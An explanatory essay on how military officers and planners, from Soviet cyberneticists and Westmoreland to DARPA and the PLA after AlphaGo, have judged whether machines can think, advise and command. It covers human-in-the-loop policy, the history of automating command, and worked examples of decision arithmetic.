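# How military officers judge whether AI can think, advise and command

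## What commanders decide and what machines might do

Military command is the legal authority to direct forces and the responsibility for the result. Since the Cold War, officers, strategists and engineers have argued over how much of a commander's work a machine can do. Early computers offered a way to sort reports and calculate plans. Newer systems also draft plans, suggest targets and play wargames, which are simulated conflicts in which players or programs make the decisions. Some use language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. The argument is partly technical, but it is also about who may order soldiers to risk their lives and who is responsible if the order is wrong.

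### One decision about a reserve

The following case is invented but typical of the decisions commanders make. A brigade of a few thousand soldiers is defending a river. Two of its battalions hold the bank, and a third waits in the woods behind them as the reserve. Early in the afternoon, a forward post reports enemy engineers bridging the river in the north. Twenty minutes later, a drone crew sees vehicles gathering in the south. If the colonel in command sends the reserve north and the northern bridge is a feint, the southern battalion will have no reserve behind it. The order would also be hard to reverse, because a battalion already fighting may be unable to withdraw.

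The colonel has a staff, the officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise a commander. Intelligence officers compare the reports, remove duplicates and estimate what the enemy is trying to do. Operations officers work out several courses of action, each a complete way to carry out the mission: send the whole reserve north now, send one company and hold the rest, or scout for another hour. Logistics officers check whether the roads and fuel are adequate for each one. The staff then play out the options against the enemy's likely responses and usually recommend one. The colonel accepts, changes or rejects it, and the staff turn the decision into an order. Although the staff may have done most of the thinking, only the colonel can give the order.

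A good order includes the commander's intent, a statement of purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Here the intent might be to keep enemy tanks off the near bank until dark, so that the division can counterattack in the morning. If the major leading the reserve finds the northern road blocked, the major can work out from the intent what to do instead. Mission command is the practice of stating the aim and leaving subordinates to choose the method. NATO defines it as clear, centralised intent with decentralised execution, but *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that many writers stretch this into centralised planning with only the execution left to subordinates, a description that would also fit the Russian army. The same essay traces the practice to Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when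 armies came to move too fast and over too much ground for one headquarters to direct them. Sensors and AI may now weaken that reason for delegating, since a general who can watch every company on a screen can also interfere with each one.

Many Western armies describe decisions like the colonel's with the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, devised it to explain air combat. In the brigade, observing means collecting the reports, and orienting means making sense of them in the light of training, experience and culture. Deciding means choosing a course of action, and acting means moving the battalion. Boyd held that the side that goes through this loop faster and more coherently can leave its enemy reacting to a situation that has already passed. People mostly remember the part about speed, but Boyd considered orientation central. A brigade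 gains nothing by quickly sending its reserve to the wrong crossing.

### Advice, delegation and the loop

A program with an advisory role in the brigade's headquarters would provide information or recommendations, and a person would decide. It might merge the reports, estimate a 70 percent chance that the northern crossing is the main attack, and rank the three courses of action. Such software is called a decision-support system.

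In a delegated role, the machine decides and acts within limits a person has set. At noon the colonel might set a rule that the reserve moves if ten tanks are across in the north before four o'clock and the south is quiet. The program counts tanks, finds at twenty to four that both conditions are met, and sends the order. The colonel made a real decision at noon, but without knowing what would happen that afternoon.

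Officers also classify these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the order to the reserve waits on a screen until the colonel approves it. With a human on the loop, the order goes out unless the colonel stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the program is running.

These labels are less informative than they look, because the colonel is in the loop even if the screen shows only a finished order, an approval button and a countdown. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion essay, makes the general argument that a system that controls which options a person sees can steer the decision without the person noticing, and that oversight may be an illusion if the overseer relies on the same inputs as the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, would make this worse.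 Human staffs also choose which options reach the commander, so the objection probably counts against machines in particular only if the colonel is less able to check their work than the staff's. The colonel can question the intelligence officer, knows from past exercises that this officer tends to see feints everywhere, and can telephone the forward post. Whether a program allows comparable checks depends on how its makers built it and how much time there is.

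The labels also describe how a weapon is used as much as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to strike, which puts the operator in the loop.

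### What the American directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American policy on delegating force to machines. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. It is operator-supervised if a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human "in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons with having a human "on the loop."

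American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy's 2023 definitions do not use the phrase "human in the loop", though many people believe that American policy requires one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 text, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy at that time either.

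The directive also does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the setting. Allied wording is about as flexible. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses the standard of "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

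On a plain reading, the directive does not cover the brigade's program, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and advising a commander where to send a battalion is staff work. It is less clear whether the directive covers advice about what to strike. It counts software that prioritises targets or cues them to an operator as part of a semi-autonomous weapon when the weapon itself uses that software, but much of this work now happens in separate planning systems. Just Security says it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action belongs, and asks the Pentagon to clarify this in its next revision.

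That revision was due by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new text had been reported by late 2026, though one may exist, and the January 2023 version remains the latest publicly known. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill in Congress that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law without specifying what human judgement would look like.

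### Four questions that officers run together

People arguing about machines in command tend to shift between four questions: whether a machine can think, whether it should decide, whether it can judge better than a person, and whether people can learn from it. Answering one does little to settle the others.

Armies have long let machines make decisions without assuming that the machines think. A mine explodes without anyone's approval. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars on its own. The case for such weapons depended on how narrow the task was and how bad a mistake would be, not on whether the machine could think.

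Better judgement would not give the program the authority to command either. If it picked the true crossing eight times in ten over many exercises and experienced colonels picked it six times, a colonel would have a strong reason to listen to it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues, however, that a court can convict and punish a commander who errs but not a robot. The essay concedes that the demand for someone to blame may be partly emotional, since the public rejects robot taxis after an accident even if they are safer than human drivers. It still defends the demand because people need protection from arbitrary acts of the state and courts must be able to correct those acts. Current American policy also assumes that command belongs to people, since the White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals.

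The colonel who set the rule at noon can often still stand trial, but Just Security describes a case where this is doubtful. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt single vehicles and break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The argument from responsibility therefore limits how much a commander can hand over to a machine, and for how long, however skilled the machine is. It also means that a colonel who ignores a reliably better adviser and loses the battalion has to answer for that decision.

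An officer might learn a good deal from a program that understands nothing, provided it makes moves the officer had not considered and the officer can work out why they succeeded. Even a program with excellent judgement might teach very little if the officer cannot understand the reasons for its decisions.

### What "think" means, and the commander's glance

Military writers use "think" in at least three senses. The simplest is calculating, such as working out whether a reserve can reach a river crossing before the enemy's tanks do. The second is judging under uncertainty, such as deciding whether an attack on a bridge is a feint when reports conflict and some are false. This draws on what logicians call abduction, which is inferring the best explanation from incomplete and unfamiliar evidence. The third is understanding what is at stake, such as what it means for a battalion to die at the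 river or for the town behind it to fall.

A machine could plainly do the first, and perhaps the second, without the third. The Pentagon's definition of AI, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports it, covers machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. This definition concerns performance and does not require understanding. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions in the defence bill, had the third sense in mind when she said, in a statement that NOTUS quotes, that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Her remark is not evidence about how well a program predicts, and better prediction scores would not address her objection.

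The faculty that officers most often claim for humans is the *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance". Earlier military writers used the term largely for the ability to judge terrain by eye. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used it mainly for a mental ability. Rapin (2024), in *Clausewitzian Coup d’Oeil*, shows that the term occurs only three times in *On War*, all in the chapter on the genius for war. It means the rapid grasp of a truth that the ordinary mind misses or reaches only after long study. The "truth" here is the right decision. Clausewitz linked the *coup d'oeil* closely to resolution, the strength to act on that insight. He also wrote of a "tact of judgement", a feel that comes from the experience of war, which Rapin treats as related but less purely intuitive.

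A colonel who looks at two bad reports and knows that the real attack is in the south has *coup d'oeil*, if the colonel turns out to be right. A machine might meet the part of Clausewitz's definition about quickly seeing truths that usually take long study, since a program could do that study in seconds. The other part, about seeing truths that ordinary study does not reveal, is harder to test because a lucky guess looks the same to an observer. Resolution hardly seems to apply to a machine, which has nothing to fear. Clausewitz was comparing great commanders with ordinary ones. He took Frederick the Great and Napoleon as his models, and most colonels lack the faculty as he described it. Anyone who argues that machines should not command because they lack *coup d'oeil* therefore has to explain why armies entrust brigades to people who lack it too.

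### What counts as evidence

The sources for these opinions vary widely in their value as evidence. A serving general's speech is good evidence of what a service wants its officers and legislature to hear, but weak evidence that a system works. An essay from a war college, a school for experienced officers, normally represents only the views of the officer who wrote it. An article in an official army newspaper shows what the political authorities were willing to print, which may be settled policy or one side of an internal dispute. Manufacturers, according to Just Security, often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

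Experiments can measure a program's performance only on the task the experimenters built and by the score they chose. A test of the reserve decision could count how often a program and a group of colonels pick the crossing that the scenario's writer intended. Nobody can make such a count in a real battle, because the colonel carries out one course of action and never sees how the others would have ended.

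## Cold War plans to automate command in Moscow and Washington

Soviet scientists argued about whether machines could think before most Soviet headquarters had a computer. The argument began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* notes that the state and the military kept building computers throughout. After Stalin's death, scientists made the field respectable and then had to explain what it implied about the mind.

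According to Kirtchik, the view that prevailed treated computers as tools to think with. Its defenders held that a computer calculates by fixed rules, so it can reproduce existing patterns but cannot create a new idea. They also held that human thought is a social product, built up over generations of living and working together, so a machine could imitate it without having it.

In his 1961 short story "Game", the engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov argued against the idea that machines can think. The organisers of a congress gather 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and have them pass zeros and ones to each other by a set procedure. After some hours the players learn that together they have been translating a phrase from Portuguese into Russian. Since none of them knew this, the organiser concludes that a machine cannot think either. The philosopher John Searle published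 a very similar argument, the "Chinese room", in 1980. A common reply to Searle also applies to Dneprov: a brain can understand Portuguese even though no single brain cell does. A general might also point out that the players did translate the phrase.

In June 1962, about a thousand specialists in Moscow discussed whether machines can think, and a 1964 CIA assessment describes their views. Nearly everyone agreed that models could reproduce human intellectual activity. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin said that a machine could still solve only problems that people set, using methods that people put into it. Viktor Glushkov, a leading Ukrainian cyberneticist, replied that some machines already posed and solved smaller problems of their own while solving a large one. He thought a machine could be "smarter" than a person or even a group, though never smarter than human society as a whole.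 The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov went furthest, arguing that if thought is defined by what it does, a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is a thinking being. The US Army Foreign Science and Technology Center later translated a Soviet collection that includes Kolmogorov's essay on automata and life.

CIA analysts believed that Kolmogorov's side was winning. Kirtchik finds that even enthusiasts for cybernetics came to see the computer as a tool. Her account is more reliable on how the debate ended, because the CIA was reading the open literature while the debate was still going on. The CIA also expected Soviet AI research to advance at least as fast as Western work. In 1986, however, Germogen Pospelov, the main organiser of Soviet AI research, told the Academy of Sciences that the country's information technology was in a deplorable state compared with that of the leading capitalist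 countries.

Pospelov added that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", and then asked the Academy to set up a council for it. These positions are compatible if AI means control. Since the mid-1960s his namesake Dmitry Pospelov had been developing "situational management", a way of modelling real situations in systems too complex to formalise completely. Kirtchik asks whether a machine that cannot think can control, and the Soviet answer was roughly that it could help people to control.

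### What officers wanted to calculate

Soviet officers used "troop control" to mean all the work of directing forces. Rear Admiral Zotov divided it into three links in *The Theory of Logical-Mathematical Research of Military Actions*, which he wrote in 1964 and the CIA translated in 1978. First, staffs collect and process information about both sides. Next, they make calculations and the commander makes the decision, which Zotov called the main act of control. Finally, the headquarters sends out orders and checks that subordinates carry them out. Zotov wrote mainly about the calculations that come before the decision.

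His article appeared in the secret edition of *Military Thought*, a Ministry of Defence journal that circulated down to division commanders. Articles like this are fairly good evidence of what officers believed, because they were writing for colleagues who used the same equipment, and several complained about that equipment at length.

Zotov's main example is a fleet with orders to disrupt enemy shipping in a certain area, by a given amount and for a given time. A planner could in principle take the data on ships, ports, forces and weather and write "a gigantic algorithm", a fixed series of steps that would produce the best method of attack once someone filled in the values. Zotov thought such an algorithm would usually distort reality or give an answer too vague to use. It would leave out decisive factors, such as how the enemy responds, and planners could estimate many of the quantities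 only within broad limits.

Combining estimates with wide ranges can quickly produce a result too imprecise to use. Suppose a submarine has a 20 to 60 percent chance of finding a convoy and, if it does, a 30 to 70 percent chance of sinking a particular ship in it. The chance of doing both is 6 to 42 percent. An admiral who has to stop a quarter of the traffic cannot tell from this whether one submarine per convoy is enough.

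For the time being, Zotov proposed dividing an operation into parts, such as deployment, the main task, pursuit or retreat, and regrouping, and modeling each one separately. This makes the mathematics manageable, but someone still has to fit the parts together, for instance by deciding whether to accept heavy early losses for a better position later. He also expected calculations made during a battle to be rougher than those made beforehand, because real conditions always differ a little from those the programmer assumed.

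### The minutes available for a decision

The main reason for automating any of this was nuclear war. General-Major Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov explained the timing to students at the General Staff Academy in 1968, in a lecture that became the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976). Control is fast enough only if

$$T_{con} + T_{act} \le T_{crit}$$

Here $T_{con}$ is the time needed to collect information, process it, decide and send orders (the control cycle). $T_{act}$ is the time the forces need to act on the orders. $T_{crit}$ is the point after which the orders no longer have the planned result because the information behind them is out of date.

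The lecturers applied this to a retaliatory launch of Soviet strategic missiles. The table shows how many minutes are left for the control cycle, depending on which American missile is coming and what detects it.

| Soviet missile and source of warning | Polaris A-3 attack | Minuteman attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newer type, 3 minutes to launch, radar | 12 | 14 |
| Newer type, space-based warning | 17 | 30 |
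| Older type, 20 minutes to launch, radar | −5 | −3 |
| Older type, space-based warning | 0 | 13 |

In the top row, radar gives 15 minutes of warning against a Polaris and the newer missile takes three minutes to launch, which leaves 12. The older missile takes 20 minutes to launch, five more than the warning allows, so no computer in a headquarters could have made it launch in time. Replacing the older missile gained 17 minutes and warning from space gained between 5 and 16, while computers could save only some of the time that was left.

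Anureyev and Khabarov told their students that computers do not replace the commander at any stage of automation. They also said that automation had gone further with weapons, where whole air-defence units were using automated control systems, than with staffs. An aircraft's speed, height and position are already numbers, they explained, but the dealings between the departments of a staff, or between one level of command and the next, are much harder to formalise.

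### Marshal Zakharov's three stages

Marshal Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, described the plan for automating headquarters in a 1970 article in *Military Thought*, translated in the CIA's *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment* (1975). In the first stage, each headquarters would get computers, keyboard calculators and punched-card machines. Officers would still gather and prepare the data by hand, and the machines would only do the calculations. Zakharov said that the General Staff and some other central bodies were finishing this stage. Their computers calculated the balance of forces, the likely results of massed nuclear strikes and the movement of troops. One set of programs for planning the use of strategic forces contained about 200,000 commands, and institutes were developing about 300 more problems for the computers to solve.

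In the second stage, computers would connect to communications lines and store shared information. An officer at a desk could call up a report on how many enemy missile launchers were in an area, and several calculations could use the same data at once. The rocket forces already had something close to this. Their computer complex worked with an automatic control system called SIGNAL to help replan strikes as the situation changed.

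The third stage would join these separate systems across many levels of command. Reports would automatically update the stored data, and a headquarters could display the situation in a chosen region on screens. Zakharov wrote that experimenters had checked the basic parts on a special computer, so one could "hope" for a practical system in the coming years.

Zakharov acknowledged that research institutes took so long to write programs that some problems were out of date before the programs arrived. Headquarters paid little attention to the programs until they were delivered, and often had to send them back. Different makes of computer could not easily exchange data. Staffs had also automated single calculations without studying how information moved through the headquarters, and nobody had worked out how to keep large stores of data current. Planning an operation in one theatre involved several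 thousand items with eight to ten characteristics each, and mobilisation involved tens of millions of item designations. Zakharov wanted staffs to cut and standardise their paperwork before entering it into computers.

Like the Academy lecturers, Zakharov insisted that computers do not replace the "creative activity" of commanders and staffs. It is hard to say what this excluded, because computers were already recommending which targets to assign to strategic nuclear forces, allowing for enemy countermeasures, and an earlier generation of officers would probably have called that creative work. If an activity stops being creative once a machine can do it, his claim could never be wrong.

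### Why faster sums were not enough

A dispute in the same journal two years earlier shows how far the army was from Zakharov's third stage. General-Lieutenant P. Kurochkin of the communications troops had proposed a cheaper approach, in which armies and fronts (groups of armies) would put the civilian Minsk-22 computer on trucks and use existing communications instead of waiting for special military equipment. He based this on a trial in the Leningrad Military District called OPYT (Russian for "experience" or "experiment"), in which the computer solved certain staff problems on average 3.1 times faster than officers did by hand. *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976) contains five separate replies to his proposal.

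Colonel Kolgushkin argued that sending reports three times faster would not help if the enemy could still launch first or move the launcher. According to theoretical calculations, reports had to travel 20 to 30 times faster, with data reaching staffs two to five minutes after an event.

Colonel Chernyshev reported that after a massed nuclear strike, a division needed one to two hours to collect and process a full report of the situation, and a front needed four to five. An American Lance missile would stay at its launch position for only 20 to 25 minutes. In a model he described, machines did all the calculations about forces and weapons while people handled all the information, and the control cycle became only 16 percent shorter. Even instant calculation would have left about five-sixths of the delay in the model, which came from collecting, copying, coding and sending reports. Another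 model suggested that troops could begin to act three to four times sooner if automation started at the battalion rather than at the army's headquarters.

Communications were also too unreliable, according to Colonel Malenko. Existing wire lines garbled about one character in a thousand, and radio at least one in a hundred. An automated system could tolerate at most one in ten thousand. In a division, the reports on nuclear strikes alone came to about 1,200 words, which at six characters a word would mean about seven errors by wire and more than seventy by radio. A clerk can usually correct a misspelt word from its context, but the automated system would send enciphered data without redundancy, so a single wrong character could make the computer produce a wrong answer. Kurochkin's remedies included reading messages back by hand and sending everything three times, which used up the time the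 computer saved.

Colonel Khabarov was less negative. He pointed out that 30 officers took two months or more to work out one version of a plan for allocating people in a mobilisation. A computer could do it in eight to ten hours, so a staff could compare several versions and choose the best. His example is consistent with Chernyshev's, because mobilisation planning is mostly arithmetic on data that clerks have collected in peacetime, whereas a battle requires new data every few minutes from people under attack.

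Colonel Sagaydak blamed the army's organisation as much as its technology. He thought the money spent without coordination over the previous decade could have paid for a substantial part of a proper system. Developers had also worked independently, so some of their equipment was incompatible.

### Druzhinin and Kontorov on the commander's decision

V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov tried to describe the decision itself in *Concept, Algorithm, Decision*, published in Moscow in 1972 and translated by the US Air Force. The CIA's *Review of Decision (A Soviet View)*, a 1975 memorandum to a General Wilson, called the book the best synthesis of the subject the reviewer had read. The book draws on game theory, psychology and computing, and uses characters from the American thriller *Seven Days in May* to illustrate different ways of thinking.

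The book sets out a program for operational decisions that, according to the reviewer, closely follows the "estimate of the situation" taught to American officers. Much like the brigade staff's work on the reserve, that estimate goes from the mission through the comparison of courses of action to the decision. A headquarters can write much of the middle as a procedure, but someone still has to supply the mission and accept the result. Druzhinin and Kontorov also discussed the limits of human perception, memory and thought, which help explain why a commander would want a machine to do the intermediate work.

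One of their proposals was to replace the question "what does the enemy intend to do?" with questions about how possible each action is. The earlier example of the colonel defending the river can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the staff initially think a northern and a southern attack equally likely. They judge that the enemy would build a visible bridge in the north with a probability of 0.8 if the northern attack were real, and 0.4 if it were a feint. The report of bridging therefore doubles the odds of a northern attack, from even to 2 to 1. They also judge that vehicles would gather in the south with a probability of 0.3 if the real attack were in the north, and 0.6 if it were in the south. The report of vehicles gathering therefore halves the odds, returning them to even.

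The arithmetic is easy to automate and keeps the colonel from giving the latest report too much weight. But the result depends on the 0.4, which is someone's opinion of how often this enemy fakes a bridge. To decide where to send the battalion, the colonel needs more than a probability of one half and must also compare what the brigade would lose by being wrong in the north with what it would lose by being wrong in the south.

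The reviewer noticed that the book was not quite consistent about who decides. In one passage, the principle is that a group works on the problem and one man makes the decision, but the last page refers to group thinking "thanks to automation". In another work, written with his colleague Bondarenko, Druzhinin looked forward to a time when engineers could synthesise human thought. This hope puts him closer to Kolmogorov than to the official view of the computer as a tool, but it did not describe any existing system.

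The memorandum warned that if the Soviet Union applied these ideas, its "national nervous system" would become much superior to the American one. It offered no evidence that any headquarters had done so, and the complaints in *Military Thought* were reason to doubt it. Soviet officers later wrote about a more limited kind of automation, in which a computer retrieves a solution that the commander prepared in calmer conditions for a similar case. This resembles the rule the colonel sets at noon for moving the reserve. If the situation that afternoon is unlike any stored case, the computer may still offer the nearest match.

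### Westmoreland's ten years

On 14 October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff and a former commander of American forces in Vietnam, told the Association of the United States Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield." He expected sensors to watch the enemy around the clock, computers to help evaluate the intelligence, and automated fire control to direct weapons that almost always hit with the first round. The Army would then need fewer soldiers to find the enemy and hold him in place. Westmoreland wanted the system to help the tactical commander make sound and timely decisions, and did not propose to automate command itself.

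His confidence came from Vietnam, where American forces had scattered acoustic and seismic sensors along supply routes. The largest such system, the Air Force's Igloo White, relayed signals from the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to a computer centre in Thailand, which helped direct aircraft to suspected trucks. Many American officials did not believe the Air Force's figures for how many trucks it destroyed. Detecting a tremor does not establish what caused it, and one road through a jungle is much easier to watch than a whole battlefield.

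By October 1979 the Army was introducing TACFIRE, a computer system for directing artillery, and American aircraft had been dropping laser-guided bombs for years, but the Army had nothing like continuous surveillance of a battlefield. Part of Westmoreland's description came true about twelve years late, in the Gulf War of 1991, when prototype JSTARS radar aircraft tracked Iraqi vehicles over large areas of open desert.

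### Expert systems for the fleet and the Army

In October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military technology, requested about 600 million dollars over five years for a more ambitious plan, *Strategic Computing*. DARPA proposed a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for a Navy carrier group. The naval work soon extended to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, and DARPA added a battle-management project for the Army.

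Battle management was to rely largely on expert systems. An expert system stores knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", which programmers usually write by interviewing experts in the task. A separate part, the inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions match the known facts, adds the rule's conclusion to those facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a destroyer escorting a carrier loses its sonar. Two other destroyers could replace it. One is two days away, and the other is one day away but due for repairs next week. The program has four rules:

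1. If an escort has no working sonar, the carrier has a gap in its protection.
2. If there is a gap, any available destroyer with working sonar is a candidate.
3. If a candidate is due for repairs within two weeks, reject it.
4. Recommend the remaining candidate that can arrive first.

The first rule finds the gap, the second produces two candidates, the third rejects the nearer ship, and the fourth recommends the ship two days away. An officer who asks why can read the chain of rules and check each one. But if there are no enemy submarines within a thousand miles, the gap may not matter, and the program will still recommend moving a ship unless someone has written a rule for that case.

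Some expert systems also handled uncertainty. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, gave each conclusion a number for how strongly the evidence supported it. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, it combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This rule of thumb can mislead if both rules depend on the same evidence, as two intelligence reports often do.

DARPA planned a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations into the early 1990s. Large expert systems of the time had a few thousand rules. The plan called for much faster systems with tens of thousands of rules, along with programs that could understand spoken English. The finished battle-management system was to interpret uncertain data, forecast likely events and suggest courses of action with reasons. Once the commander chose one, the system would draw up the detailed plan and monitor its execution.

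The Pacific Fleet received working software. The best-known program, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), monitored the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one became unavailable. Another program helped planners compare forces in a simulated campaign. The Army's project got as far as demonstrations but did not produce planning software for general use. By the time *Strategic Computing* ended in 1993, DARPA had spent about a billion dollars on it and moved much of its attention from machine intelligence to faster computers.

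The clearest success was DART, a scheduling tool that grew out of the same line of DARPA research. American planners used it in 1990 and 1991 to work out how to move troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia. DARPA officials later claimed that DART had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI over thirty years, but they had an interest in justifying that spending, and the claim is hard to check. DART let a staff revise a huge transport timetable quickly enough to compare alternatives, which is roughly what Khabarov's computer did for mobilisation.

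The two forecasts come out differently for each part of the commander's work.

| | Westmoreland, by October 1979 | *Strategic Computing*, by 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Mostly wrong: no continuous surveillance of a battlefield | Mostly unmet: the fleet's programs relied on data that people reported |
| Calculation | Partly right: computers were starting to direct artillery | Largely met, with much faster machines |
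| Planning | Little promised, and staffs still planned mostly by hand | Partly met: useful for ship assignments and transport, but no general battle planner |
| Decision | Left to commanders, where it stayed | Left to commanders, where it stayed |

The last row deserves little credit as a prediction, because Westmoreland and DARPA both assumed that people would go on deciding, and neither built anything that could have tested whether a machine might decide better. A test of FRESH could show that it found a suitable ship faster than a staff officer with a card file, but its rules didn't cover whether the fleet should send the ship at all.

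## AlphaGo and the Chinese military's expectations of machine command

FRESH, the American fleet's expert system, could only apply rules that programmers had written for it. AlphaGo, a program built by the London AI laboratory Google DeepMind, learned to play the Chinese board game Go mostly from examples and practice. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016) reports that many people had expected such a win to be another 10 to 30 years away. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces, were soon discussing what the match meant for commanders.

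### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Xinmin Weekly (2020), a Shanghai magazine, reports that players choose from about 250 moves a turn in a game that can last 150 turns, so a computer cannot work through every continuation. Chess programs face a milder form of this problem, but they can score a position partly by adding up the pieces. The scoring formula in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had more than 8,000 factors, according to the Taiwanese mathematics magazine 數理人文. Programmers had no comparable formula for Go, because the best players judge a position largely by intuition and struggle to say exactly what they mean when they talk of stones having "good shape".

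AlphaGo used two neural networks, which are programs with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training to give better answers. Given a board position, the policy network estimated how likely a strong player would be to choose each move, and the value network estimated who was winning.

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how AlphaGo trained first on human games and then on games against itself. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. A copy of the network then played earlier versions of itself and was adjusted to make moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. DeepMind trained the value network on another 30 million positions from self-play, each paired with the result of its game.

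During a match, AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations. It followed one line of play after another from the current position, and at each step took the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far of lines that went through the move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough playout to the end of the game, and used that average to update $Q$ for every move in the line. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

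Suppose, with invented numbers and $c$ set to 1, that the search has tried 100 lines. An obvious move has a probability of 0.6, and its 80 lines have averaged a 50 percent chance of winning, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. An odd move has a probability of only 0.1, but its four lines have averaged 55 percent, so it scores 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.75. The search therefore tries the odd move next. If its results hold up, the search will keep returning to it until it has been tried more often than the obvious one. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that its policy network had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human.

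DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with only the rules, played 29 million games against itself and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11, as Xinmin Weekly reports.

### What Chinese officers saw in the match

On 2 April 2016, eighteen days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and the "intelligentization" of command. The PLA uses this word for a stage of military development in which AI becomes as important as information technology is now. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023), a study of Chinese military AI, describes it as the stage after mechanisation and "informatization", the spread of digital networks through the force. The head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission has said that AI could let China overtake more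 advanced militaries "on the curve", as one driver passes another on a bend.

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) is a study of Chinese-language sources for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It found that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, had taken much of its early thinking about AI from the game of Go. One commentary Kania quotes compares the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. Chinese readers would have found the comparison familiar. Go players speak of *shi*, roughly the potential in a position, and Predictive Analytics and Futurism (2016) notes that people often connect the idea with national strategy.

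Officers had a better argument than this resemblance, because a Go player's feel for good shape is closer to the *coup d'oeil*, the commander's rapid grasp of a situation, than calculation is. They could dismiss Deep Blue's win as calculation, which Soviet marshals had been happy to leave to machines. If a network can learn this kind of judgement from examples, an army may not need its best generals to explain theirs as rules, as the builders of expert systems had needed their experts to do. According to Kania, influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could plan at the level war requires and might do it better than humans. The Joint Staff Department, which helps run PLA operations, cited the match as evidence of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and planning.

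The PLA was working on command systems before the match. A team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defence Technology began a project on them in 2006 and had reportedly given some units an experimental version by December 2015. Chinese media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders, but Kania found little detail about what it did. PLA researchers had also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s to generate courses of action and predict their results during a battle.

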